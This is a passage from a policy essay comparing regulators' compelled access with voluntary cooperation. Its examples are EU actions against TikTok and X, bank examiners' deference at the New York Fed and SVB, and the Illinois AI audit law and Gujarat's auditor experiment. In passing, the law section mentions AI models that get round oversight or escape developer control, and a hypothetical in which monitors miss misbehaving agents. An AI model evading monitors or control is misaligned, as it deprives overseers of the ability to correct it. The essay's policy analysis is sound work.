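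The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it must also propose another way to provide access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

TikTok might offer the psychologist weekly averages, for example, arguing that minute-by-minute records would reveal how its algorithm works. Averages would be useless for her question because they hide what a teenager does after a reminder appears. The regulator could reject the offer and let her analyse the full records on a secure system that prevents copying. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), commercial considerations may change how a company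 gives access but do not automatically justify refusing it. The company can ask for mediation, which has a time limit and does not bind the regulator.

The regulation's examples of available data include people's networks of relationships, the posts each person saw, and the results of company tests of new features before launch. The academics in the 2020 study could not get individual network data from Meta. Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, though these need not be complete. The catalogues make researchers less likely to miss data they didn't know to ask for.

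Researchers who get non-public data must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. The regulator must put an overview of each reasoned request, and of any later amendment, on the public portal. If a request for records of compulsive use appears there and no paper follows, others can ask why. No similar register exists for AI evaluators' requests for developers' conversation logs.

But Article 40 only gives researchers a right to data, and it does not oblige a platform to run an experiment. The 2020 study needed Meta's permission to change thousands of people's feeds at random, which is the best way to find out how a feed affects them. The psychologist can study experiments that TikTok has already run, but if it never tested a stricter reminder, she will have no results to request.

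### The case against TikTok's design

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. The investigation covered the app's addictive design, the "rabbit holes" its recommendations can create, and the experience of minors.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced its first conclusion about the design, which named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok constantly rewards people with new videos, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) reports that officials based the conclusion on TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, and its answers to several information requests. They also reviewed scientific research and interviewed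 experts on subjects including behavioural addiction.

The Commission accused TikTok of not properly assessing the risk and of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also said that TikTok's safeguards did not seem to work, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

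The accusation about risk assessment is probably the stronger of the two. To support it, the Commission needs to show what TikTok knew or could have measured, and what the company wrote down. The claim that the design reduces users' self-control is causal, and the announcement relies on research showing what such features "may" do. It gives no figures for night-time use or how often people open the app.

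TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing, but the public can't read it, so outsiders have to choose between the Commission's summary and TikTok's denial. The 2020 study was easier for outsiders to check. A list of its papers hosted by Dartmouth links to the plans the researchers registered in advance and to data and code for repeating the analysis.

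The Commission made further accusations in July, about cyberbullying and predatory behaviour towards children, and on 6 November, about the algorithm behind the For You feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) adds that pressing the "not interested" button may not be enough to stop them.

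In November, the Commission suggested changes that would affect TikTok's business more than a reminder to take a break would. It proposed that the app stop using watch time as a signal for recommendations and rely more on what users say they want. People often watch things they would rather not have seen, so this would give more weight to their considered choices. A senior official admitted to AFP that the EU was targeting a business model based on engagement. In the 2020 study, by contrast, Meta did not let the academics test new designs.

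These three sets of findings were still preliminary in November, more than two and a half years after the proceedings began. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of the group's annual turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

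### The decision against X

The case against X, formerly Twitter, has gone further. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

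The obstruction of researchers accounted for €40 million of the fine. Marsh and Seiling (2026) examine the evidence in detail in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Both work for organisations that campaign for or study researchers' access, so they are not neutral, but they mostly rely on the text of the decision. For five months after the right to public data took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply to researchers but gave them two weeks to answer its own questions.

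In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of applications. The European Parliament elections took place the following month, and enforcement came too late for researchers who wanted to study manipulation on X during the campaign. The Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the fine 17 months later.

X also read the law narrowly. It turned down researchers based outside the EU and argued that a project had to concern risks in the EU directly and exclusively. X could therefore reject a study of foreign interference in elections worldwide even if several of those elections were European. The Commission rejected both readings. It also said that researchers need no academic affiliation to get public data, and that X must not charge them for it or forbid them to collect it automatically from the website. The access X did grant was equivalent to a subscription that anyone could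 buy for $5,000 a month.

The public learned most of this from a copy of the decision that Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee released on 28 January 2026 and said they had obtained under subpoena. The Commission must publish a version of the decision after considering the rights of everyone named in it, but it had not yet done so. The Republicans presented the decision as proof of European censorship, but releasing it also gave the Commission's criticism of X more publicity. Most of the figures on applications were blacked out, but the 4.7% was left visible.

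X appealed to the EU's General Court in February. TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations* reports that the company complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and breaches of its right to defend itself. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that an assistant attorney general said his department would not tolerate European attempts to control American companies. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and that the court would decide.

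Under the order, X had to improve researchers' access within 90 working days of the decision, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The appeal had a longer timetable.

### Ofcom's information notices in Britain

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has comparable powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can fine a company that ignores an information notice up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Failing to comply can also be a crime. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager, who may be prosecuted for not taking reasonable steps to get the notice answered. This gives the manager a reason to check the answers, which a fine on the company may not.

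Before Ofcom decides that a company has broken the Act, it must send a provisional notice and consider the company's reply. The company can use this reply to correct mistakes, but Ofcom writes the conclusion. Ofcom must then publish details of the decision, leaving out confidential material.

Ofcom has less freedom to disclose information that never leads to a decision. The Communications Act 2003 generally forbids it to disclose what it learns about a particular business without that business's consent, and an unlawful disclosure is a criminal offence. There are exceptions, including one for disclosures that help Ofcom do its job, but an official who is unsure whether that one applies has a personal reason to leave out an awkward fact. The omission could look like deference to the company, even though the official feared prosecution rather than losing access.

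A notice also works badly against a company with little to lose in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

### What compulsion changed

The main difference between the Meta study and the European cases is who could stop the work.

| | Meta's 2020 election study | Researchers using non-public data under Article 40 | The Commission's case against TikTok |
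|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions? | The academics, within limits set by Meta | The researchers, if they study systemic risks in the EU | The Commission |
| Who controlled the data? | Meta | The regulator decides how researchers get access | TikTok, but it had to answer requests |
| Could the company refuse? | Yes, on privacy or legal grounds | It can only ask for changes | Only at the risk of a fine |
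| Who decides what to publish? | The academics | The researchers, who must publish their results | The Commission, which must publish a final decision |
| Could outsiders test new designs? | No | No | No, but the Commission can demand changes |

Compulsion affected which questions got asked. TikTok probably would not have invited outsiders to investigate whether its most successful features undermine self-control, and then let them recommend switching those features off. The Commission also published three sets of accusations against the company in nine months, whereas an evaluator that needed TikTok's goodwill for its next project would have had good reason to stop after the first.

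Publication seems to depend as much on the details of the law as on the power to get information. The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act both require regulators to publish their decisions, but under the AI Act, the Commission could fine a chatbot developer without having to tell the public why.

Delay remains a serious problem, because a company keeps the profits from a feature while the case continues. To use invented figures, suppose a feature brings in 1% of a company's turnover each year, and the company sees a 50% chance of eventually paying the maximum fine of 6%, which makes the expected fine 3% of annual turnover. The company would do better to drop the feature if the case takes two years, because it would earn only 2%, but better to fight if the case and appeals take five years, because it would earn 5%. The Commission does consider how long an infringement lasted, but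 the 6% limit stays the same however long the case takes.

Litigation can also lead to changes without producing findings. In September TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, AFP reported. Teenagers in Alabama got restrictions sooner than those in Europe, but the agreement avoided a trial where the state would have had to present its evidence in public.

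Political pressure has not stopped the Commission from announcing findings against platforms so far. It announced its finding on TikTok's addictive design only days after a report from the House Judiciary Committee, according to Computer Weekly's *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. In July it also told Meta to change the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram, while the American government was attacking the fine against X. TikTok might have been an easier target than Meta, because its parent company is Chinese and Washington had less reason to defend it. The pressure may still affect which cases the Commission opens and how large its fines are, and outsiders could not easily see either effect.

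## Bank supervision: deference despite legal access

In its cases against TikTok and X, the European Commission used a legal right to information and then criticised the companies in public. Banking is a better test of whether such a right is enough, because bank examiners' right is broader and much older. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keeps teams of examiners inside the largest American banks. Yet reviews in 2009 and 2023 found that its examiners had noticed risks but had been slow to press banks about them.

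None of those examiners needed a bank's permission to return the following year, so their deference must have had other causes. Some of these could also affect an AI regulator.

### What examiners can demand and why they keep it secret

Banks must by law provide "any and all information and documents" that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York requests, according to a statement by the New York Fed (2014), which supervises several of Wall Street's biggest firms. The New York Fed assigned between 12 and 40 people to each large firm, while Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) and two other federal regulators issued a statement on protecting banks' most sensitive information, but the regulators retained access to it at all times during an examination.

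The public sees almost none of what examiners learn. Most of it is confidential supervisory information, a broad category that covers examination reports, supervisory assessments and anything derived from them under the Federal Reserve's rules (eCFR). Banks are bound by these rules too, so a bank may not publish even a good rating to reassure its customers. The Freedom of Information Act gives Americans access to many government records, but its exemption for bank supervision protects far more than traditional examination reports, according to Open Banker.

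The main argument for this secrecy is that publicity can destroy a healthy bank. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has 15 in cash. It also has loans that are worth 90 if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only 72 if it has to sell them this week. If depositors wait, the bank will have 105 and can pay everyone. If they all want their money at once, it can raise only 87, and the last to withdraw lose money. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw as soon as she expects others to. A published criticism could start a run even if it concerned a minor fault that the bank was already fixing.

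This argument gives little support to secrecy about AI products. When someone stops using a chatbot because of a critical report, the chatbot doesn't get worse for the people who still use it.

Another argument for secrecy, that it preserves candour between banks and supervisors, applies more directly to AI developers. AFC and IBCA, two trade groups that want the rules reformed, still accept this argument. A banker who expects privacy may volunteer a problem that no examiner would have known to ask about.

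Secrecy can also protect the supervisor. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Bill Hagerty complained that officials had used the rules to avoid scrutiny by Congress. Hagerty (2026) writes that in 2022 the president of a regional Federal Reserve Bank cited confidentiality when she refused to tell a senator why an institution had lost its account at the central bank. According to that senator's staff, she had earlier acknowledged that the information was not confidential.

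Regulators were reconsidering the rules on confidential supervisory information in 2026, mainly for the benefit of banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's review aimed to help banks work together against fraud and to reduce the risk of abuse by supervisors. The FDIC and OCC proposed letting banks share the information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). Neither change would give depositors access to examiners' findings.

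### David Beim's review of the New York Fed

In the spring of 2009, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed had missed the risks behind the financial crisis. Dudley gave him unlimited access and the help of eight senior staff, on condition that the results stayed secret. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that Beim interviewed dozens of employees and wrote a 27-page report.

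Examiners told Beim they were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors. Managers made decisions by consensus and put findings through layers of vetting, which often softened the wording and weakened the demands on the bank. Some people thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and so had been less aggressive in finding and following up problems. One supervisor said he had watched "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting. Senior officials asked Beim to delete that remark, but he refused.

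The fear that examiners described to Beim was mostly of their own bosses. ProPublica's account of the report mentions no examiner who worried that a bank would stop cooperating. Beim thought examiners deferred to banks partly because they naturally wanted to stay on good terms with people they saw every day, and a legal right to documents does not change that.

He did find that some New York Fed staff depended on permission, but from their own colleagues. Staff called relationship managers worked permanently at each bank, and the specialists who examined particular risks felt that these managers acted as gatekeepers. A specialist who annoyed a relationship manager might find it harder to do her job, even though the bank had no right to turn her away.

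Beim said the promise of secrecy had helped his team because they didn't have to hold anything back for fear of exposure. But it also meant that outsiders could not press Dudley to act on the report. The report became public only in 2011, when the commission Congress had set up to investigate the financial crisis released it among hundreds of other documents, and hardly anyone noticed. The New York Fed says it incorporated Beim's recommendations in a major reform of supervision that began that year.

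### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with 13 years' experience in bank compliance, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired under this reform. She joined its team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011 and lost her job seven months later. In that time she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life used the recordings for an investigation published in September 2014.

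One episode comes close to the deterrence that Brundage and colleagues describe among AI evaluators. On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, Goldman told the examiners about a deal it would close that Sunday. For a fee, Goldman would hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years, which would reduce the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team, thought the deal was legal but "shady". After the team questioned Goldman, one examiner worried that they were pushing too hard and said he didn't want to discourage the bank from disclosing such things in the future.

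The examiner who made the remark was worried about losing information that Goldman volunteered, which the law protects less well than access to documents. Goldman had to answer any question the examiners asked, but it had told them about this deal before they knew to ask. Only one person made the remark, though, and the rest of the team went on discussing how to show its displeasure. The team favoured a letter that expressed concern without requiring Goldman to do anything. It is unclear from the recordings whether the team ever sent it.

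The other episode concerned Segarra's own finding that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Silva pressed her to change it, asking why they couldn't say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra would not agree, but offered to accept being overruled once she had submitted her conclusion. A week later Silva fired her. Her other manager had already advised her to sound less conclusive and to use "definitely" only when her colleagues agreed.

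Silva said he was worried about the New York Fed's lawyers, who had decided that Goldman did have a policy. He believed they had stopped taking him seriously after he called the Santander deal fraudulent. In the recorded meeting he was trying to protect his standing within the New York Fed, and Goldman did not have to make any threats.

Segarra may have been wrong about the policy, since Silva had found a section on conflicts of interest in Goldman's code of conduct and the bank said it had long had a comprehensive approach. But the Goldman executive responsible for conflicts had told Segarra that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest, and two compliance experts who read the code for ProPublica thought it fell short of the Federal Reserve's guidance. Bernstein (2015) reported in *High-level Fed committee overruled Carmen Segarra's finding on Goldman Sachs* that examiners stationed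 at other large banks had endorsed her conclusion before senior officials rejected it.

The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra purely because of her performance, and pointed out that she had never been an examiner before and had demanded $7 million to settle her claim. ProPublica reported that the New York Fed described the case in court as a disagreement with senior colleagues over how to interpret a policy. The courts never decided who was right, because a judge dismissed her suit on the grounds that the facts did not fit the whistleblower law she had relied on. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal (Second Circuit, 2015).

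Confidentiality rules made the dispute harder to judge. The New York Fed asked the court to remove parts of Segarra's complaint from public view because they contained confidential supervisory information, and it cited the same rules when it declined to comment further. The rules were meant to prevent bank runs, but here they also kept evidence about the supervisor's own conduct from the public.

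The recordings still had effects. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, Elizabeth Warren accused Dudley of telling the lead investigator to back off when Goldman was unhappy. Dudley denied that the tapes showed supervision was failing, according to Legal News (2014). Goldman changed its conflicts-of-interest policy after the story appeared, and the Federal Reserve later changed how it supervised the largest banks, American Banker reported.

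### The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March.

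Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review of how its supervisors had handled Silicon Valley Bank. In his letter introducing the results, released on 28 April 2023, he wrote that they had "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023). The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

| Weakness | When supervisors saw it | What they had done when SVB failed |
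|---|---|---|
| Losses if interest rates rose | Examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Issued their first formal finding in November 2022; planned a lower rating but had not finalised it |
| Too little ready money for withdrawals | Six findings on 2 November 2021 | Lowered the bank's liquidity rating from "strong" to "satisfactory" in August 2022 |
| Weak board, risk management and internal audit | Repeated observations while the bank was still rated satisfactory | Issued three urgent findings in May 2022 and a "deficient" rating in August; an enforcement agreement was still in draft |

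In its chapter on supervision, the Federal Reserve explains why the "deficient" rating took so long. A new team began supervising SVB in 2021 because the bank had grown large enough for stricter supervision. The team considered the lower rating that autumn, but decided with senior colleagues that it lacked the evidence to overturn the satisfactory rating the previous team had given only a few months earlier. Supervisors issued the lower rating about nine months later. They then began drafting the enforcement agreement, which several offices had to approve. Nearly seven months after the rating, they had not finished it.

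In 2021 Federal Reserve staff told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a separate agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Staff said they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes the result as a "consensus-driven environment" in which supervisors kept accumulating evidence.

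The review does not attribute the delay to a fear that SVB would withhold information. On 1 December 2022, supervisors warned senior officials in a memo that SVB's greatest risk in a recession was running short of cash, and that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. More access might have helped supervisors understand the danger sooner, but they had not acted decisively on the information they already had.

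Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputed that supervisors were timid, arguing that they had been "plenty assertive", but about compliance processes and the wrong risks. The list of open findings partly supports this, since only seven of the 31 directly concerned interest rates or liquidity, while many concerned computer systems. This pattern is equally consistent with honest misjudgment and with a subtler form of deference, in which an examiner criticises a bank's password controls without challenging how it makes its profits. An AI evaluator can similarly report a jailbreak without asking whether a chatbot makes its users dependent.

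The reviewers had not supervised SVB, but they were Federal Reserve employees. They had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight, according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023). Barr's review also placed part of the blame on policies introduced before he took office. But outside reviews support its main criticism. Congress's audit office found that supervision had "lacked urgency", according to JD Supra, and the Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, concluded that examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising rates affected SVB's investments.

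The Federal Reserve (2023) published more than two dozen documents with the review, including supervisory letters and examination results that it would normally have kept secret. It said releasing them was in the public interest because the events, including SVB's failure, were exceptional. By then, publication could no longer start a run on the bank.

If SVB had survived, the same documents would almost certainly still be secret. The public doesn't learn about examiners who deferred to a bank that happened to survive, or about those who quietly made a bank fix a dangerous problem, so nobody can work out from the published cases how often examiners defer.

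### Why examiners gave way

Consensus and fear of being wrong have the best support, because they appear in all three cases. An examiner who accuses a healthy bank of serious failings has made a visible mistake, and the bank will complain. If she says nothing about a weak bank and it fails years later, she shares the blame with dozens of colleagues. Layers of review add to this imbalance, because each reviewer can weaken a finding and few have a reason to strengthen it. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reported that Barr wanted a culture in which supervisors could act despite uncertainty.

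The review says the regional staff supervising SVB may also have deferred to the central bank's headquarters, because headquarters took part in decisions about SVB and graded their office. In 2022 the same headquarters staff praised the SVB team's "superior ability". An AI regulator could face a similar problem if ministers wanted to attract developers, and a legal right to test models would not protect its staff from pressure by those ministers.

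Career moves between supervisors and banks are another plausible cause of deference, though there is less direct evidence for it in these cases. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a reason not to antagonise it. American Banker reported that senators pressed for tighter limits on such moves after the recordings came out. Segarra does not fit this explanation well, because she had applied to Goldman at least three times and was still one of its harshest critics. AI evaluators have the same incentive, since developers can offer them jobs, and OpenAI's cooling-off rules for its assessors are meant to weaken it.

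Working inside a bank may itself make examiners less objective. Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of another bank regulator, told a New York Fed conference that embedded analysts struggle to stay objective because they get used to reviewing material that management presents, according to Fortune (2016). The New York Fed rotates its examiners for this reason. Embedded assessors at AI developers have so far stayed for weeks or months, but the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend would need a similar rotation rule.

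Of the possible causes of examiners' deference, dependence on a bank's goodwill has the least support in this evidence. The only direct support is the examiner's remark about discouraging Goldman from volunteering information. This is consistent with a legal right to access removing most of the pressure to keep a bank's goodwill, but it also shows that a lot of deference can remain without that pressure. AI evaluators who depend on permission presumably also have these other reasons to hold back. An evaluator that softens a report may therefore have reasons other than its dependence on the developer, and a law that guaranteed access might change less than its supporters hope.

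### Publishing what a firm has not fixed

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US, follows a rule that makes findings harder to suppress. It publishes the faults its inspectors find in particular audits, without naming the companies whose accounts were audited. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it can publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm doesn't fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

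The deadline gives the firm a reason to act and changes what an inspector has to decide. An AI evaluator who depends on a developer has to choose to publish damaging findings. Under a similar rule, the evaluator would be expected to publish if the problem went unsolved, and would have to justify not publishing.

The board can again defer to a firm when it decides whether a remedy is good enough. The process can also be slow. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of the accounting firm Deloitte from a report it had completed in May 2008. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that period, so a rule for AI would need a much shorter deadline. Such a rule would also work less well for findings about human influence, because the people already affected would not learn of a problem that was fixed privately.

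### Expert reviews at the firm's expense

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order an expert review of a financial firm under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA decides what the expert should investigate, and either chooses the expert itself or lets the firm choose one, subject to its approval. The firm pays either way. An AI developer under such a rule could not avoid an awkward subject by hiring an evaluator willing to leave it out, though an evaluator who hoped for other work from the developer might still be lenient.

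The report goes to the FCA and usually to the firm. The public usually doesn't see it, because the law restricts what the FCA can disclose about a firm without consent. In 2014 the FCA ordered a review by an expert of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The expert finished the report in 2016, and the FCA published only a summary in 2017. The business owners could read the full report in February 2018, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee published it.

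## Audits required by law: Illinois and an experiment in Gujarat

Illinois has passed a law that will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Each developer will choose and pay the auditor itself. The law gives state officials no power to reject that choice, whereas the FCA can reject a financial firm's choice of expert when it orders a review of the firm.

An auditor who wants to be hired again will therefore have a reason to please the developer. Researchers studied the same arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. Their reports became much more accurate after a set of reforms that stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

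### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit. The audits begin in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that trained an equally powerful model with investors' money would not need an audit until its revenue passed that threshold.

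The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act. The developer's main duty is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer handles models that get round oversight when its own staff use them. But the developer sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, so it could pass the audit by following a lax framework. The Act does not require the auditor to test any model.

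Another duty could make the audits more thorough. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer tells the public that its monitors reliably catch misbehaving agents, but its internal tests show that they miss one in five. The auditor would have to look at the tests to check the public statement.

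The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

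The audits therefore cover human oversight only where a failure could be disastrous, and they don't cover AI models' influence on people. A chatbot that shifted millions of voters' political opinions would damage no property, and even if emotional dependence on a chatbot contributed to many deaths, they would probably not come from a single incident.

### Who controls the auditor and the report

The Act contains some protections for the auditor's independence. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the developer may not make payment depend on the results, and the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in AI safety.

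But the state does not license auditors or check their work, and a developer can hire a different one each year without giving a reason. The Act also does not specify whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest. A consulting firm might care more about a large contract to install AI systems than about its audit fee.

The developer must show the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but an auditor who can't take notes may find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

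Employees who know about a problem may hesitate to tell the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include the auditor. This omission could matter a great deal, given that OpenAI dismissed a researcher who said the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

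In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It can make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

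The requirement to explain every redaction is stronger than the terms of METR's report in May. But the developer writes the explanation, whereas Transluce can write its own about what OpenAI removes. The Illinois Act gives the auditor no right to object publicly, and it lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements.

State officials receive the redacted report too. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that they may eventually obtain the full text, perhaps through a lawsuit. But under the normal procedure, only the company and the auditor can judge whether a redaction protects a real secret or hides an unwelcome finding.

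The penalties are also small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. The European Commission's fines for the largest AI developers can be hundreds of times higher. A company that defied the Illinois law would probably worry more about the publicity than about the fine.

### California and the proposed federal law

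California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois by regulating evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *Senate Bill No. 813*, 2026). The law lets a state agency designate organisations as independent verification organisations if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

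Designation could help developers that want a credible audit find a competent auditor. But it does not require unwilling developers to be audited, and a company can still choose the most lenient organisation on the list.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would combine the two approaches. Organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers every six months. This is twice as often as in Illinois, which is an advantage because models change quickly. Auditors who did poor work would also risk losing their federal licences. But the department also houses CAISI, which the government reportedly told to stop publishing its findings, so auditors might have to worry about offending officials as well as developers.

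| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, every six months |
| Does government approve the auditors? | No | Yes, if they seek designation | Yes, by licence |
| What risks does it cover? | Catastrophic | Safety and risk more generally | Catastrophic |

The federal bill, if passed, could replace the audits in Illinois. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a federal law instead if the state has designated that law and that law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

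California's law leaves the most room for studying human influence, though it doesn't specifically require anyone to do so. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version defined a "covered audit" as one that checks compliance with state law or follows an "advanced safety standard". Under that definition, an audit could cover emotional reliance if such a standard addressed it. But a developer worried about the results could choose not to commission an audit.

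### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the original scheme, each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

On paper, Gujarat's scheme had stronger safeguards than the one in Illinois. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

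The audit system still worked badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors had presumably skipped some of the measurements.

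Working with the regulator, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
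- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants under the old system. They could then compare the auditors' readings with independent measurements in both groups.

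Under the old system, auditors filed many false reports. For suspended particles, a harmful form of air pollution, they reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants. A reading in that range made a plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean.

| | Old system | New system |
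|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between audit and re-check, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |

The researchers combined different pollutants on one scale by using the standard deviation, which measures how much pollution readings vary. On this scale, the new system removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting. It also reduced false reports that pollution was within legal limits by about 80%.

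In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across the experiment, the same firms tended to report higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the new system's effect did not come just from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution.

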